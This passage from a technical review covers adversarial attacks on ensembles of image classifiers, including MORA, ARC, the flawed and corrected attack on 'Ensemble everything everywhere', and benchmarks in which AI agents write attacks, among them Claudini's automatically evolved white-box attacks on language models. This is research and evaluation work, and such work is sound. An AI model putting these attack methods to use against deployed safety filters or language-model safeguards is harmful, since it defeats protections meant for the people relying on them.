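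That network uses *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies an adversarially trained network after training. Before each activation function, it replaces values close to a channel's average with the average, which blocks small variations. This creates flat regions that can also weaken gradient attacks, although AutoAttack includes one attack that uses no gradients. Without the change, a WRN-94-16 had reached 73.71%, so most of the robustness comes from adversarial training.

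The transformers of Wu, Song and colleagues come close with fewer parameters. The table compares them with Wide ResNets from the same study, all tested with AutoAttack at 8/255. The generated images are training images made by a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 1 million | 400 | 88.10% | 61.51% |
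| WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 50 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 50 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.94% |

These accuracies are far above the 52% reached by the best distilled ResNet-18 students and by Jung and Song's larger group, but size explains only part of the difference. Of the two WRN-28-10 networks, the one trained longer and on more generated images is 5.8 points more robust. A WRN-70-16 with more than seven times the parameters adds only 3.4 points to that, even with more generated images. A defender with small students may therefore gain more from better training data than from adding members to the group.

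Even the leading robust networks still lose some clean accuracy. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models were on average 5.85 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.5%. Across all 98 models the average gap was 12 points, or 7.6 when he compared each model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, had the smallest gap, at 4.27 points. Combining models may therefore be most useful for recovering clean accuracy, which was also the most reliable benefit of averaging in E-SMAD.

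The Wide ResNets in the table would allow a fair test of a group against one large model. Seven WRN-28-10 networks fit within the budget of one WRN-70-16, whether it is measured in parameters or operations, so the choice of measure would favour neither side. With the same training data, seven separately trained networks would have to gain about 3.4 points from averaging to match the large one. Grefenstette and colleagues' separately trained pair gained three points over a single network, which suggests that the result would be close.

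## What remains after an attack built for the ensemble

A test of seven networks against one large network is fair only if the attack is equally strong against both. AutoAttack treats its target as a single network, and a result in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard, 2022) suggests that this can make a group look more robust than it is. The paper compares one ResNet-18 with a group of four that started from different random weights, all trained adversarially on CIFAR-10.

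| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD, 7 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 84.22% | 53.56% | 46.99% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 81.86% | 52.74% | 51.58% |

Under AutoAttack the ensemble seems 4.6 points more robust than the single network, but under PGD it is slightly less robust. The single network scored 6.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while the ensemble scored only 1.2 points lower. If the ensemble had also dropped 6.6 points, it would have scored about 46%, no better than the single network. Maroto and colleagues noticed that AutoAttack's black-box attacks had not worked on the ensemble. They did not claim the gain and called for adaptive attacks that take the ensemble into account.

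A smaller gain may still be real, since the separately trained pair of Grefenstette and colleagues was still three points ahead after 500 steps. Another experiment by Maroto and colleagues gives weak evidence against a large gain. A student distilled from four teachers scored 47.96% under AutoAttack, and a student distilled from one scored 47.66%. If the four teachers together were much more robust than one, their student gained almost none of that extra robustness.

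### Why standard attacks can overrate a group

Suppose an ensemble averages its members' probabilities and there are only two classes. Each member's contribution to the gradient is p(1 − p) times the gradient of its margin, where p is the probability it gives the true class and the margin is the true class's logit minus the other class's. The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.20 at a margin of 1 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at a margin of 20.

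Scaling the gradient by such a small factor does little to weaken an attack on a single network, because FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign. An attack on an ensemble adds up the members' contributions before taking the sign, so the least certain member determines the direction for almost every pixel. If two of three members are saturated, the attack uses its steps to make the uncertain one more and more wrong, while the average probability of the true class stays at about two thirds.

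Members trained to have different gradients can also respond in opposite ways to the same attack. Suppose three members, A, B and C, each favour the true class by a margin of 1. Darkening a certain group of pixels by the full budget raises the margins of A and B by 3 each and lowers C's by 7. Brightening them by the same amount does the reverse.

| | Original image | Pixels darkened | Pixels brightened |
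|---|---|---|---|
| Margins of A, B and C | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, −6 | −2, −2, 8 |
| Average margin | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Average probability of the true class | 73% | 66% | 41% |
| Votes for the true class | 3 | 2 | 1 |

On the original image, the combined gradient favours darkening, since C's loss of 7 outweighs the other two members' gain of 6. An attack that follows this gradient fools C but does not defeat any of the ensembles. An attack that ignored C would brighten the pixels and fool A and B, which would defeat both the ensemble that votes and the one that averages probabilities. Neither change defeats an ensemble that averages logits, so the disagreement between members protects that ensemble, while in the other two it only points the attack in the wrong direction. A vote has the further problem of providing no useful gradient.

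### How MORA reweights the members

*MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) introduces an attack that can ignore a member such as C. It works like PGD but reweights the members at every step.

The attack first runs the current altered image through all K members and stops if the ensemble is already wrong. Otherwise it gives each member a weight. Let s be the member's probabilities at a temperature τ, y the true class and r the strongest wrong class. For an ensemble that averages probabilities, member k's weight is

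λₖ = s_r (1 + s_y − s_r) / (τK)

if the member is still right, and zero if the attack has already fooled it. At τ = 1 this is the rate at which the ensemble's margin falls as the member's margin falls. With two classes, a member with a margin of 1 then gets about 4,300 times the weight of a member with a margin of 10, so confident members still hardly count. Yu and colleagues therefore set τ to 5, which reduces the ratio to about 2.4. For voting they use the same formula with τ at 10. For averaged logits, all members that are still right simply get equal weight.

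With zₖ for member k's logits and z̄ for the ensemble's combined output, the attack then raises the loss

L = CE( y, softmax( β · norm(Σₖ λₖ zₖ) + (1 − β) · norm(z̄) ) )

The function norm divides a set of scores by its current margin, which makes the margin 1. This prevents enlarged logits from making the gradient vanish, which is what happened with defensive distillation. The number β sets the balance between the reweighted members and the ensemble as a whole.

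Each step moves the pixels according to the sign of this gradient, with some momentum from the previous step. The step size shrinks from twice the budget to almost nothing over 100 steps, and the image is always brought back within the budget. The attack runs once for each of five values of β between 0 and 1. A longer version adds 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes, for at most 1,400 steps per image, compared with 4,900 for AutoAttack.

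### How far the ensembles fell

Yu and colleagues tested ensembles of three, five or eight ResNet-20 members. They trained the members with ADP, GAL, TRS or DVERGE, the diversity methods described earlier, and without standard adversarial training. The table shows the eight-member ensembles' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the longer version of MORA. The attack's budget was 0.01, less than a third of the usual one.

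| Method | Probabilities, AutoAttack | Probabilities, MORA | Votes, AutoAttack | Votes, MORA | Logits, AutoAttack | Logits, MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3.94% | 1.32% | 9.21% | 1.65% | 2.05% | 1.93% |
| GAL | 37.46% | 27.44% | 31.39% | 20.16% | 30.89% | 30.66% |
| TRS | 16.51% | 15.64% | 11.85% | 10.69% | 18.27% | 18.17% |
| DVERGE | 56.71% | 55.57% | 50.04% | 46.10% | 60.52% | 60.49% |

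MORA beat AutoAttack by ten or eleven points on GAL when the members voted or averaged their probabilities, but by almost nothing on any of the four when they averaged logits. This agrees with the three-member example, in which the combined gradient was misleading only for the vote and the averaged probabilities.

The drops in accuracy are larger when measured from the figures previously reported for these defences. With averaged probabilities, eight-member GAL fell from 56.31% to 27.44%, and three-member ADP from 29.12% to 0.34%. DVERGE fell only from 59.63% to 55.57%, perhaps because its members train on adversarial examples made from one another. These results use a small perturbation budget of 0.01. At 0.03, slightly below the usual 8/255, every ensemble in the main comparison fell below 5% accuracy.

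Against an eight-member GAL ensemble with averaged probabilities, ordinary PGD left 54.6% accuracy. The shrinking step size alone lowered accuracy by 13 points, using the members' own logits by another 7, and reweighting by just over one more. When the members voted instead, reweighting lowered accuracy by nearly eight points. Much of the apparent robustness therefore came from badly tuned attacks, and the attack's special treatment of members mattered most when they voted.

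Averaging logits was usually the most robust of the three rules in these tests, even though one extreme logit can outweigh the rest. The attack often needed to fool only two of the eight members to defeat it. E-SMAD also averages logits, so AutoAttack would probably have been a good first test of it.

When Yu and colleagues attacked adversarially trained DVERGE ensembles at 0.03, however, MORA and AutoAttack agreed to within 0.1 points when the members averaged probabilities or logits. This suggests that the AutoAttack results for the adversarially trained ensembles of Deng and Mu are fairly reliable, at least for DVERGE. With averaged probabilities, accuracy under attack fell from 42.65% with three members to 40.75% with five and 39.35% with eight, while clean accuracy rose from 83.78% to 86.69%.

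### Ensembles that correct errors

ADP and GAL lost most of their robustness under a suitable attack at realistic budgets. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023) describes an ensemble built with such attacks in mind. Each class has a codeword, a string of N bits, and N small networks each predict one bit. One network may learn to separate cats, ships and trucks from the other seven classes, while another learns a different split. The ensemble picks the class whose codeword differs from the predicted bits in the fewest places.

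If every pair of codewords differs in at least θ places, the ensemble can correct up to ⌊(θ − 1)/2⌋ wrong bits. The 16-bit code has θ = 8 and corrects up to three, so an attacker has to fool at least four networks at once.

An earlier version of the idea had failed. In 2019 Gunjan Verma and Ananthram Swami reported 57.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under strong attacks with a perturbation size of 0.031. A year later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues cut this to less than 5% by calculating the gradient directly from the output bits, which avoided the later operations that had masked it. In the 2019 design, the networks in each group of four shared most of their layers. Philippon and Gagné suspected that this let one change to the input fool all four, so they made every network independent.

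Each design was tested with 200-step PGD and several variants of it. Some replaced the cross-entropy loss with a margin loss, some removed the operation that could mask the gradient, and some kept the last successful image instead of the final one. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 0.031.

| Ensemble | Clean accuracy | Standard PGD | Strongest L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
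| 16 ordinary networks | 90.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 16 bits, layers shared by four networks | 88.5% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| 16 bits, layers shared by two networks | 87.5% | 18.6% | 7.1% |
| 16 bits, independent networks | 85.8% | 41.1% | 26.4% |

An accuracy of 26.4% without any adversarial training is unusual. It suggests that giving members different tasks makes them harder to fool at the same time than giving them the same task and different starting weights. Using a code that corrects more errors did not help. A 64-bit code corrects 15 errors, but its independent networks kept only 23.6% accuracy. Philippon and Gagné suggest that with so many networks, some have to learn nearly the same division of the classes.

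Adversarial training improved the independent 16-bit ensemble further. When each network trained on images made to attack it individually, accuracy under attack rose to 41.6% with two attack steps per training image and to 44.2% with five, though clean accuracy fell to 80.7% and 75.2%. Training on images made to attack the whole ensemble gave only 34% to 36% accuracy under attack.

By contrast, Grefenstette and colleagues found that joint training was better. In a code, an attack on the ensemble needs to fool only four of the sixteen networks, so with joint training the other twelve may learn from images that barely affect them. Grefenstette's networks all had the same task, so they could compensate for one another's errors. Whether joint or separate training works better therefore seems to depend on how the task is divided among the networks.

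The sixteen networks have about half a million parameters each, or about 8 million in total, somewhat fewer than one ResNet-18. A single adversarially trained ResNet-18 keeps about 48% accuracy under AutoAttack, an attack Philippon and Gagné did not run. Their ensemble resisted adaptive attacks much better than earlier ensembles did, but it probably did not match the robustness of one larger network.

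### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In August 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed an ensemble made from a single network. Their defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", stacks copies of the image at several resolutions, adds random noise to each, and feeds the stack to the network. A small classifier attached to each of several layers makes a prediction, and a rule called CrossMax combines the predictions.

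CrossMax first shifts each layer's logits so that the layer's highest-scoring class scores zero. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers. Finally, it takes the third-highest score across the layers for each class, so that one or two corrupted layers cannot decide the answer. The defence needs no adversarial training, runs in one pass through the network, and kept high accuracy under AutoAttack. Image changes that push the network towards a class such as "cat" also look like cats to people, as often happens with truly robust networks.

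Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (November 2024) that they had broken the defence. They first tested the attack used in the original evaluation by retraining the network's last layer so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, then counting how many of these the attack could find. It found only 60%, so it was too weak to show that the defence was robust.

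Their own attack worked in stages. It replaced CrossMax with a plain average, made adversarial images for this simpler version, and transferred them to the real defence. It also averaged the gradient over several draws of the random noise. It then fine-tuned the images on the full defence, with several restarts. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images at 8/255, with each stage added to those above it.

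| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from the version with a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the full defence | 19.8% | 12.5% |
| Restarts (first version of the paper) | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Final result (revised version) | 11% | 14% |

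The last two rows differ because of a programming error. Fort tried to reproduce the attack with code that tracked the size of each change, and got inconsistent results. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that each round of the attack respected the limit of 8/255, but measured it from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change reached about 16/255 after two rounds, 24/255 after three, and up to 160/255 after all twenty, which is more than enough to turn any picture grey. The attack paper's first author accepted the finding on 10 December 2024, and two days later Tramèr, its senior author, publicly called the error "an unfortunate mistake".

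The correction removed the near-zero results, but with the limit enforced the attack still reduced accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The error arose between rounds, so it should not have affected the earlier attacks, which had already reduced accuracy to less than half of AutoAttack's figures. The fine-tuning stage may have been affected, but this is less certain. Its original CIFAR-100 result, 12.5%, is slightly below the revised final one. That could be chance, since the test used only 100 images and the defence is random, or the fine-tuning may already have exceeded the limit.

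On CIFAR-10, 11% is about what guessing would achieve, but on CIFAR-100 guessing would give 1%, so some robustness remains there. Fort also argues that Zhang and colleagues attacked a simple demonstration version. A stronger version, which used all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, kept more than 20% on CIFAR-100 in a preliminary test with an adaptive attack inside the limit. But this was the defender's own attack, and a better one could lower the figure. Maroto and colleagues' single adversarially trained ResNet-18, a much smaller network, kept 19.67% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack.

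Fort also argues that some attacks change what people see in the image. In one case the attack changed the network's classification from house to road, and in another from sea to mountain. When Fort showed both pictures to a lecture audience with a short list of classes, most people chose the same wrong class as the network. If a change really alters what people see, it seems unfair to count the network's answer as an error. Two pictures and a short list of choices are weak evidence, but the point could hold for some tiny, blurred images. It cannot explain most of the fall in accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best adversarially trained network still classifies 75% of those images correctly at the same attack budget, so at least three quarters of them remain recognisable under any change that the attacks have found.

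### A fair test for an ensemble of students

These cases suggest how to test a group of distilled students. The attacker should begin with a version of the ensemble that has a usable gradient. This means dividing the students' logits by their training temperature, averaging them without further operations, and lowering the margin

z̄_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ z̄ᵢ

instead of raising the cross-entropy. The choice of loss can decide the result. When Philippon and Gagné removed the softmax from their sixteen ordinary networks and attacked the cross-entropy, the group seemed to keep 61.3% accuracy. Adding up sixteen sets of logits had probably made the margin so large that the gradient vanished. With the margin as the loss, accuracy fell to 0.0%. Whatever simplified version the attacker uses, only success against the real ensemble counts.

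The attack must also be able to give some students more weight than others, which MORA does automatically. This weighting matters most for ensembles that vote or average probabilities, but trying it on ensembles that average logits takes little time. On one graphics card, the shorter version of MORA took at most an hour for the whole CIFAR-10 test set and the longer one 2.8 hours.

The attack needs more than a few steps, as Grefenstette and colleagues' pair of ordinary networks showed. It should also restart from several points and keep any image that fools the ensemble. Philippon and Gagné's best ensemble seemed to have 41.1% accuracy when PGD returned its final image, but 26.4% when PGD returned the last image that had fooled the ensemble. Separate code should then measure how far each attacked image is from the original. This check would have caught the error in the attack on "Ensemble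 everything everywhere".

Transfer attacks can check the white-box result even if the defended students mask their gradients. The attacker distils new students from the same teacher, or from the ensemble's own answers if the teacher is out of reach, and trains them so that their logits stay at an ordinary size. The attacker then tests the defended ensemble on images that fool all the new students, and fine-tunes the images that fail against it, as Zhang and colleagues did. If transferred images succeed where the white-box attack failed, the white-box result overstated the ensemble's robustness. Pradhan and colleagues found that one distilled student could replace two teachers for making such images, so the new students may not need much compute.

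Finally, the tester should raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. If accuracy levels off above zero, the attack is broken. Philippon and Gagné used this check, and all their ensembles fell to about 0% at a budget of 0.08. But an attack can pass this check and still be far too weak at smaller budgets, as the results for eight-member GAL with averaged probabilities show.

| Budget | PGD | MORA |
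|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53.39% | 27.44% |
| 0.02 | 10.75% | 2.97% |
| 0.03 | 0.92% | 0.17% |

PGD reduces accuracy almost to zero by 0.03, but at 0.01 it overstates robustness by 26 points. Zhang and colleagues' retraining test is more direct because it shows how many nearby adversarial examples the attack misses.

An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. A single student and one large network with the same resources as the ensemble should be attacked as thoroughly as the ensemble, since extra attempts can only lower accuracy. Neither E-SMAD nor EI-MTD has passed such a test.

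### Attacks written by AI agents

Adapting an attack takes expert work, which is one reason so many defences appear with only standard tests. AI agents may reduce that work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a student course. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images and has to write an attack that stays within the budget. The attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy.

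The agent gets the defended classifier running, makes it differentiable, tries FGSM, and then extends that to PGD. In March 2025 the best single agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 real defences, or 21%. It got 31 running and made 22 differentiable, and FGSM worked on 13. The agent never found the remedy when a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction. Another agent broke 18 of the 24 simplified defences but far fewer of the real ones. Old software was a large obstacle, since no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow.

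The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reports higher figures. Its strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the simplified defences and 37% of the real ones. These agents used models from 2025 or earlier. Later models write code much better, so agents can probably break more of the defences now.

In the March version, the agents had particular trouble attacking ensembles. Their best attack on the 2019 error-correcting code left accuracy at 62.9%, although human researchers had reduced the same design's accuracy to below 5% five years earlier. Against "Ensemble everything everywhere", the agents reduced accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.7%, while the corrected human attack reduced it to 11%. A defender therefore learns much more from an agent's success than from its failure.

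In *Claudini* (2026), agents developed new attacks on language models by repeatedly rewriting and testing attack algorithms. These white-box attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods and also worked on other models. Just tuning the settings of older attacks improved them substantially, much as tuning the step size did in MORA. *Claudini* presents the process as a step towards fully automatic adaptive testing, but it did not test ensembles of image classifiers.

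*Auto-ART* (2026) automates the checks around an attack. It first tests for signs of gradient masking, such as a large gap between white-box and black-box results, and then attacks under several norms. Its evaluation covers ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. A defender could run these checks on an ensemble of students with little effort, then have an agent write the adaptive attack.

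## Whether random choice, added noise or a formal guarantee holds up

An attacker who knows a fixed ensemble can search for one change to an image that defeats it. Some defenders therefore make the ensemble unpredictable by choosing a member at random for each query or adding random noise to the image. Defenders can also use noise to prove that no small change can alter the answer.

### One answer from a random member

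EI-MTD works by random choice, since it picks one of its six students for each request. New designs of this kind still appear, such as Memarzadehsaghezi, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*. Suppose the system picks member k with probability αₖ. For a fixed altered image x′, the chance of a correct answer is the total probability of the members that still classify it correctly:

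accuracy(x′) = Σₖ αₖ · 1[ fₖ(x′) = y ]

If each member is equally likely to be chosen, the probability of a wrong answer is the share of members that the image fools, so an image that fools two of five members gets a wrong answer 40% of the time.

The average is misleading if the attacker can try again. If each query has a 40% chance of fooling the classifier, at least one of five independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. One success is enough to get a banned picture past an upload filter or unlock a door controlled by a face scanner. A fixed ensemble that resists an image once will resist it every time. Repetition helps the defender only when the attack has to succeed more than once. For example, a car could classify the same road sign in five video frames, with a new draw for each, and take the majority answer, which would be wrong 32% of the time instead of 40%.

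*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes that randomness is often unnecessary for a defence's robustness and can weaken it against repeated attacks. It recommends testing a version without randomness alongside any random defence. One way to build such a version is to draw the random choices once, keep them, and take a majority vote over them. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that, with enough draws, this fixed vote very probably has a loss under attack close to that of the random classifier. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options open to the attacker. However, the attacker can study the fixed vote like any other fixed ensemble.

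### Why randomness might help

The main theoretical argument comes from *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020), which treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game. If neither side may choose at random, and the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering images, the game has no stable outcome. For any classifier the defender picks, the best attack on it makes another classifier preferable, and that one has its own best attack.

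They then prove that a random mixture can beat any fixed classifier. The defender finds the best attack on the fixed classifier and adds a second classifier that is the best reply to that attack. An attack that works on one of the two should fail on the other. In their toy example, an attacker can defeat the original classifier on eight points. Adversarial training blocks five of these attacks but opens four new ones, which leaves seven. If the defender instead chooses between the original and a second classifier with equal probability, two old attacks always work, while six old and three new ones work half the time, for an average of 6.5 successful attacks.

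The theorem assumes that the attacker does not randomise and is penalised for each change, and it does not quantify the gain. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) later allowed both sides to randomise and proved that an approximate equilibrium always exists. Neither result guarantees that training will find a good mixture.

Pinot and colleagues tested a simple form of random choice between two networks on CIFAR-10. They trained the first adversarially and the second in the ordinary way on adversarial examples made for the first, then used the second for a random 20% of queries. Under PGD at 8/255, the pair kept 55% accuracy, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. The attack knew the two probabilities and computed the expected loss exactly, so it seemed properly adapted to the defence.

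### The ARC attack

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that this attack had a basic flaw, because its gradient is a weighted sum of the members' gradients and so is computed for a blended classifier that the system never uses.

Suppose an ensemble picks one of two members at random with equal probability. Each member classifies the input correctly with a margin of 0.8, their gradients have length 1 and are at right angles, and the L2 budget is 1. A full-budget change along one member's gradient lowers its margin by 1, so that member misclassifies the input and expected accuracy falls to 50%. A change of the same size along the combined gradient lowers both margins by 0.71, so both members still classify the input correctly. Yet the second change produces a higher total cross-entropy, 1.30 against 1.17, so an attack that maximises expected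 loss will choose it and leave accuracy at 100%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, works through the members one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be chosen. It approximates each member as linear near the current image and finds that member's closest decision boundary. It then adds a step toward that boundary to the existing change, large enough to cross it if the step size allows. ARC keeps the new change only if expected accuracy does not rise. It repeats the round many times within the budget. For linear members and two classes, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that ARC always finds a successful change if one exists and every member classifies the original correctly. They also proved that PGD on the expected loss can miss it.

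They rebuilt the pairs of Pinot and colleagues with several architectures. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Random pair, PGD | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WRN-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

Every pair was less robust than its first member alone. The single networks faced only PGD, which may slightly overstate their robustness. In another test that avoids this problem, Dbouk and Shanbhag varied how often the ResNet-20 pair used each member, and ARC did the least damage when the system always used the first. Giving PGD ten random restarts did not strengthen the attack. Accuracy rose slightly, to 62.95%, because restarts select the change with the highest loss, which need not fool any member.

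They also chose at random among three networks trained with DVERGE, which trains members to resist attacks on one another. Each network withstood about 87% of the adversarial examples made for the others. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the ensemble was 43.36% accurate under PGD but only 14.88% accurate under ARC, so the fact that attacks rarely transferred between members was again poor evidence of safety.

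### How much random choice can gain

A year later Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when random choice helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of images on which an attacker can make each of two members fail. Let q be the share on which the attacker can fool either member but no single change fools both. Choosing between them with equal probability gives a failure rate of

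(η₁ + η₂ − q) / 2

This is lower than the better member's rate only if q exceeds the difference between η₁ and η₂. Otherwise the defender should always use the better member. Unequal probabilities are never the only best choice for two members, although they can be for three or more.

The condition explains why the earlier pairs failed. The first ResNet-20 failed on 54% of images and its partner on essentially all of them. Random choice would have helped only if q had been above 46%, which would have required the two networks to share no adversarial change on about 84% of the images where the first was vulnerable.

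For M members sorted from the lowest failure rate to the highest, the best possible result is

η ≥ min over k of ( ηₖ / k )

Choosing at random among three students that each fail on 48% of images, like the CGARD students described earlier, could therefore reduce the failure rate to 16% at best. The rate could not exceed 48%, because random choice, unlike averaging, is never less robust than its weakest member. If two members are each vulnerable on a different 30% of the images, random choice has an expected failure rate of 30%, but an average can fail on 60% if the fooled member is always confident enough to outweigh the other.

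Practical gains are much smaller than the bound allows. Dbouk and Shanbhag's training method, BARRE, adds members one at a time. Each new member starts from the previous one's weights and trains on images altered to fool the whole random ensemble, including the new member. They compared BARRE with separate adversarial training and with MRBoost, which trains members in sequence and combines all their outputs. The table shows results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, attacked with ARC at 8/255.

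| System | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 80.96% | 48.72% | 1.1 billion |
| Random choice of four, trained separately | 80.99% | 51.43% | 1.1 billion |
| Random choice of four, BARRE | 83.54% | 52.13% | 1.1 billion |
| Combined answer of four, MRBoost | 85.07% | 52.15% | 4.4 billion |

Choosing a network at random gained 3.4 points and matched the combined answer with a quarter of the computation, but it needed four times the memory of one network. Most of the gain came from training the networks separately. That is encouraging for students distilled one by one from a robust teacher, though nobody has run ARC on EI-MTD's students. These figures are averages over random draws, so they apply to an attacker who gets one try per image.

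### From 90.8% to 18.2%

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built a defence to show how far a test like AutoAttack can go wrong. If they had stopped at AutoAttack, their results would have led to a much larger claim. They placed a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the denoiser adversarially for at most one epoch at a tiny learning rate. The denoiser hardly changed the image, but it made the gradient useless to attackers. They then chose at random among three such models for every prediction and every gradient computation.

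The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. The classifiers behind the front ends had adversarial training at only 2/255. The first three rows are cumulative, and the last row is for a separate attack.

| Attack | One model | Random choice of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Square added | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Transfer from the classifiers without front ends | 15.2% | 18.2% |

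The front end stopped the gradient attacks, and random choice stopped Square. Square makes a random change to the image and keeps it if the model's score gets worse. When a different model answers each query, the score also varies with the model, so it no longer reliably shows which changes help. The same effect appears in ordinary ResNet-18 networks without a front end. Square cut accuracy to 1% for one network, but only to 76% for a random choice among three. Plain PGD still cut the accuracy of the three-network ensemble to 2%.

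For the adaptive attack, Boytsov and colleagues made adversarial examples for the classifiers alone and passed them to the complete system. This worked because the front end barely alters the image. Random choice had hidden the weakness from the Square attack but removed almost none of it. The three-point difference between one model and three may be chance, since the 500-image sample gives a margin of error of about four points.

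AutoAttack does work against some random ensembles. The same team combined three adversarially trained networks of different architectures, without front ends. PGD, which used the gradient of one random draw at a time, left accuracy at about 65%. The random version of AutoAttack, which averages 20 gradient estimates per step, reduced it to between 29% and 47% when combined with Square. That is slightly below the members' average accuracy under PGD. These figures may still be too high, because the attack follows an averaged gradient and the team did not run ARC.

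### Repairing defensive distillation with noise

Other defences add noise to hide the logits. The Carlini-Wagner attack beat defensive distillation by using the logits directly, and Liang and Samavi (2023) present noise and voting as a repair in *Advanced defensive distillation with ensemble voting and noisy logits*. Their method adds fresh Gaussian noise to the image at every query, which makes every layer's output noisy. The noise lowers accuracy, so many networks vote to recover it.

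*Towards Robust Deep Learning With Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (Liang and Samavi, 2021), an earlier version, used 50 networks with the same architecture and temperatures from 10 to 500. Liang and Samavi made Carlini-Wagner examples for one network at a time and tested them on the whole group. They also added together the changes made for two or three networks. On CIFAR-10, the noisy ensemble had 90.8% accuracy on clean images and 88.0% on the single-network examples, compared with 89.3% on the same kind of attack without noise. The noise therefore gave no benefit on CIFAR-10, and the ensemble was safe mainly because the examples transferred poorly. On MNIST, noise raised accuracy from 22.2% to 72.2% when the attacker added three changes together. The tests were small, with 15 original images for the first attack and 20 for the last.

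*DENL* (Yazdani, Karimi and Samavi, 2023) uses ten networks with different architectures and temperatures from 10 to 100. It trains them first separately and then together, with a loss that rewards correct predictions and penalises correlation between the members' outputs. It reports 98.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the single-network attack and 97.46% under an attack that adds two changes together. Those percentages count only images that the ensemble had classified correctly before the attack. Its clean accuracy was 81.01%, so the first figure corresponds to about 80% of all test images. A plainer ensemble with one architecture, no joint training and no noise already scored 94.48%.

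These attacks were weak. Yazdani and colleagues set the Carlini-Wagner confidence margin κ to zero, so each example only just crossed one network's boundary. Such examples transfer badly to other networks, and a little noise can push them back across the boundary. More importantly, neither the 2021 paper nor *DENL* reports an attack that searched for a single change to the input that would fool the ensemble as a whole.

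An attacker can do this by treating the noise as part of the function. With z̄ for the members' average logits, after dividing each member's by its temperature, and η for the noise, the attacker follows

∇ₓ E[ z̄(x + η) ] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓz̄(x + ηᵢ)

At each step, the attacker averages the gradients from n noisy copies of the current image. The random error shrinks as 1/√n, so 100 copies reduce it tenfold. Liang and Samavi add noise to the image instead of the logits because an attacker could average away noise on the logits and recover the exact values. But the attacker does not need the exact logits of the clean image, because the system classifies noisy images and the average over those is the right target.

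Carlini and colleagues recommend building attacks over many random draws. Having a huge number of possible random values may not make the attack much harder, because a change that works on a moderate number of draws will often work on new ones too. They also suggest first testing the attack with the randomness fixed at a single value. If it still fails, the attack is faulty and the randomness isn't what is stopping it.

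### Proving that the answer cannot change

Randomised smoothing uses the same noise to obtain a guarantee. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes the problem as many tiny "islands" around ordinary inputs, on which the classifier's answer changes sharply. Taking the classifier's majority answer over many points near an image removes their influence.

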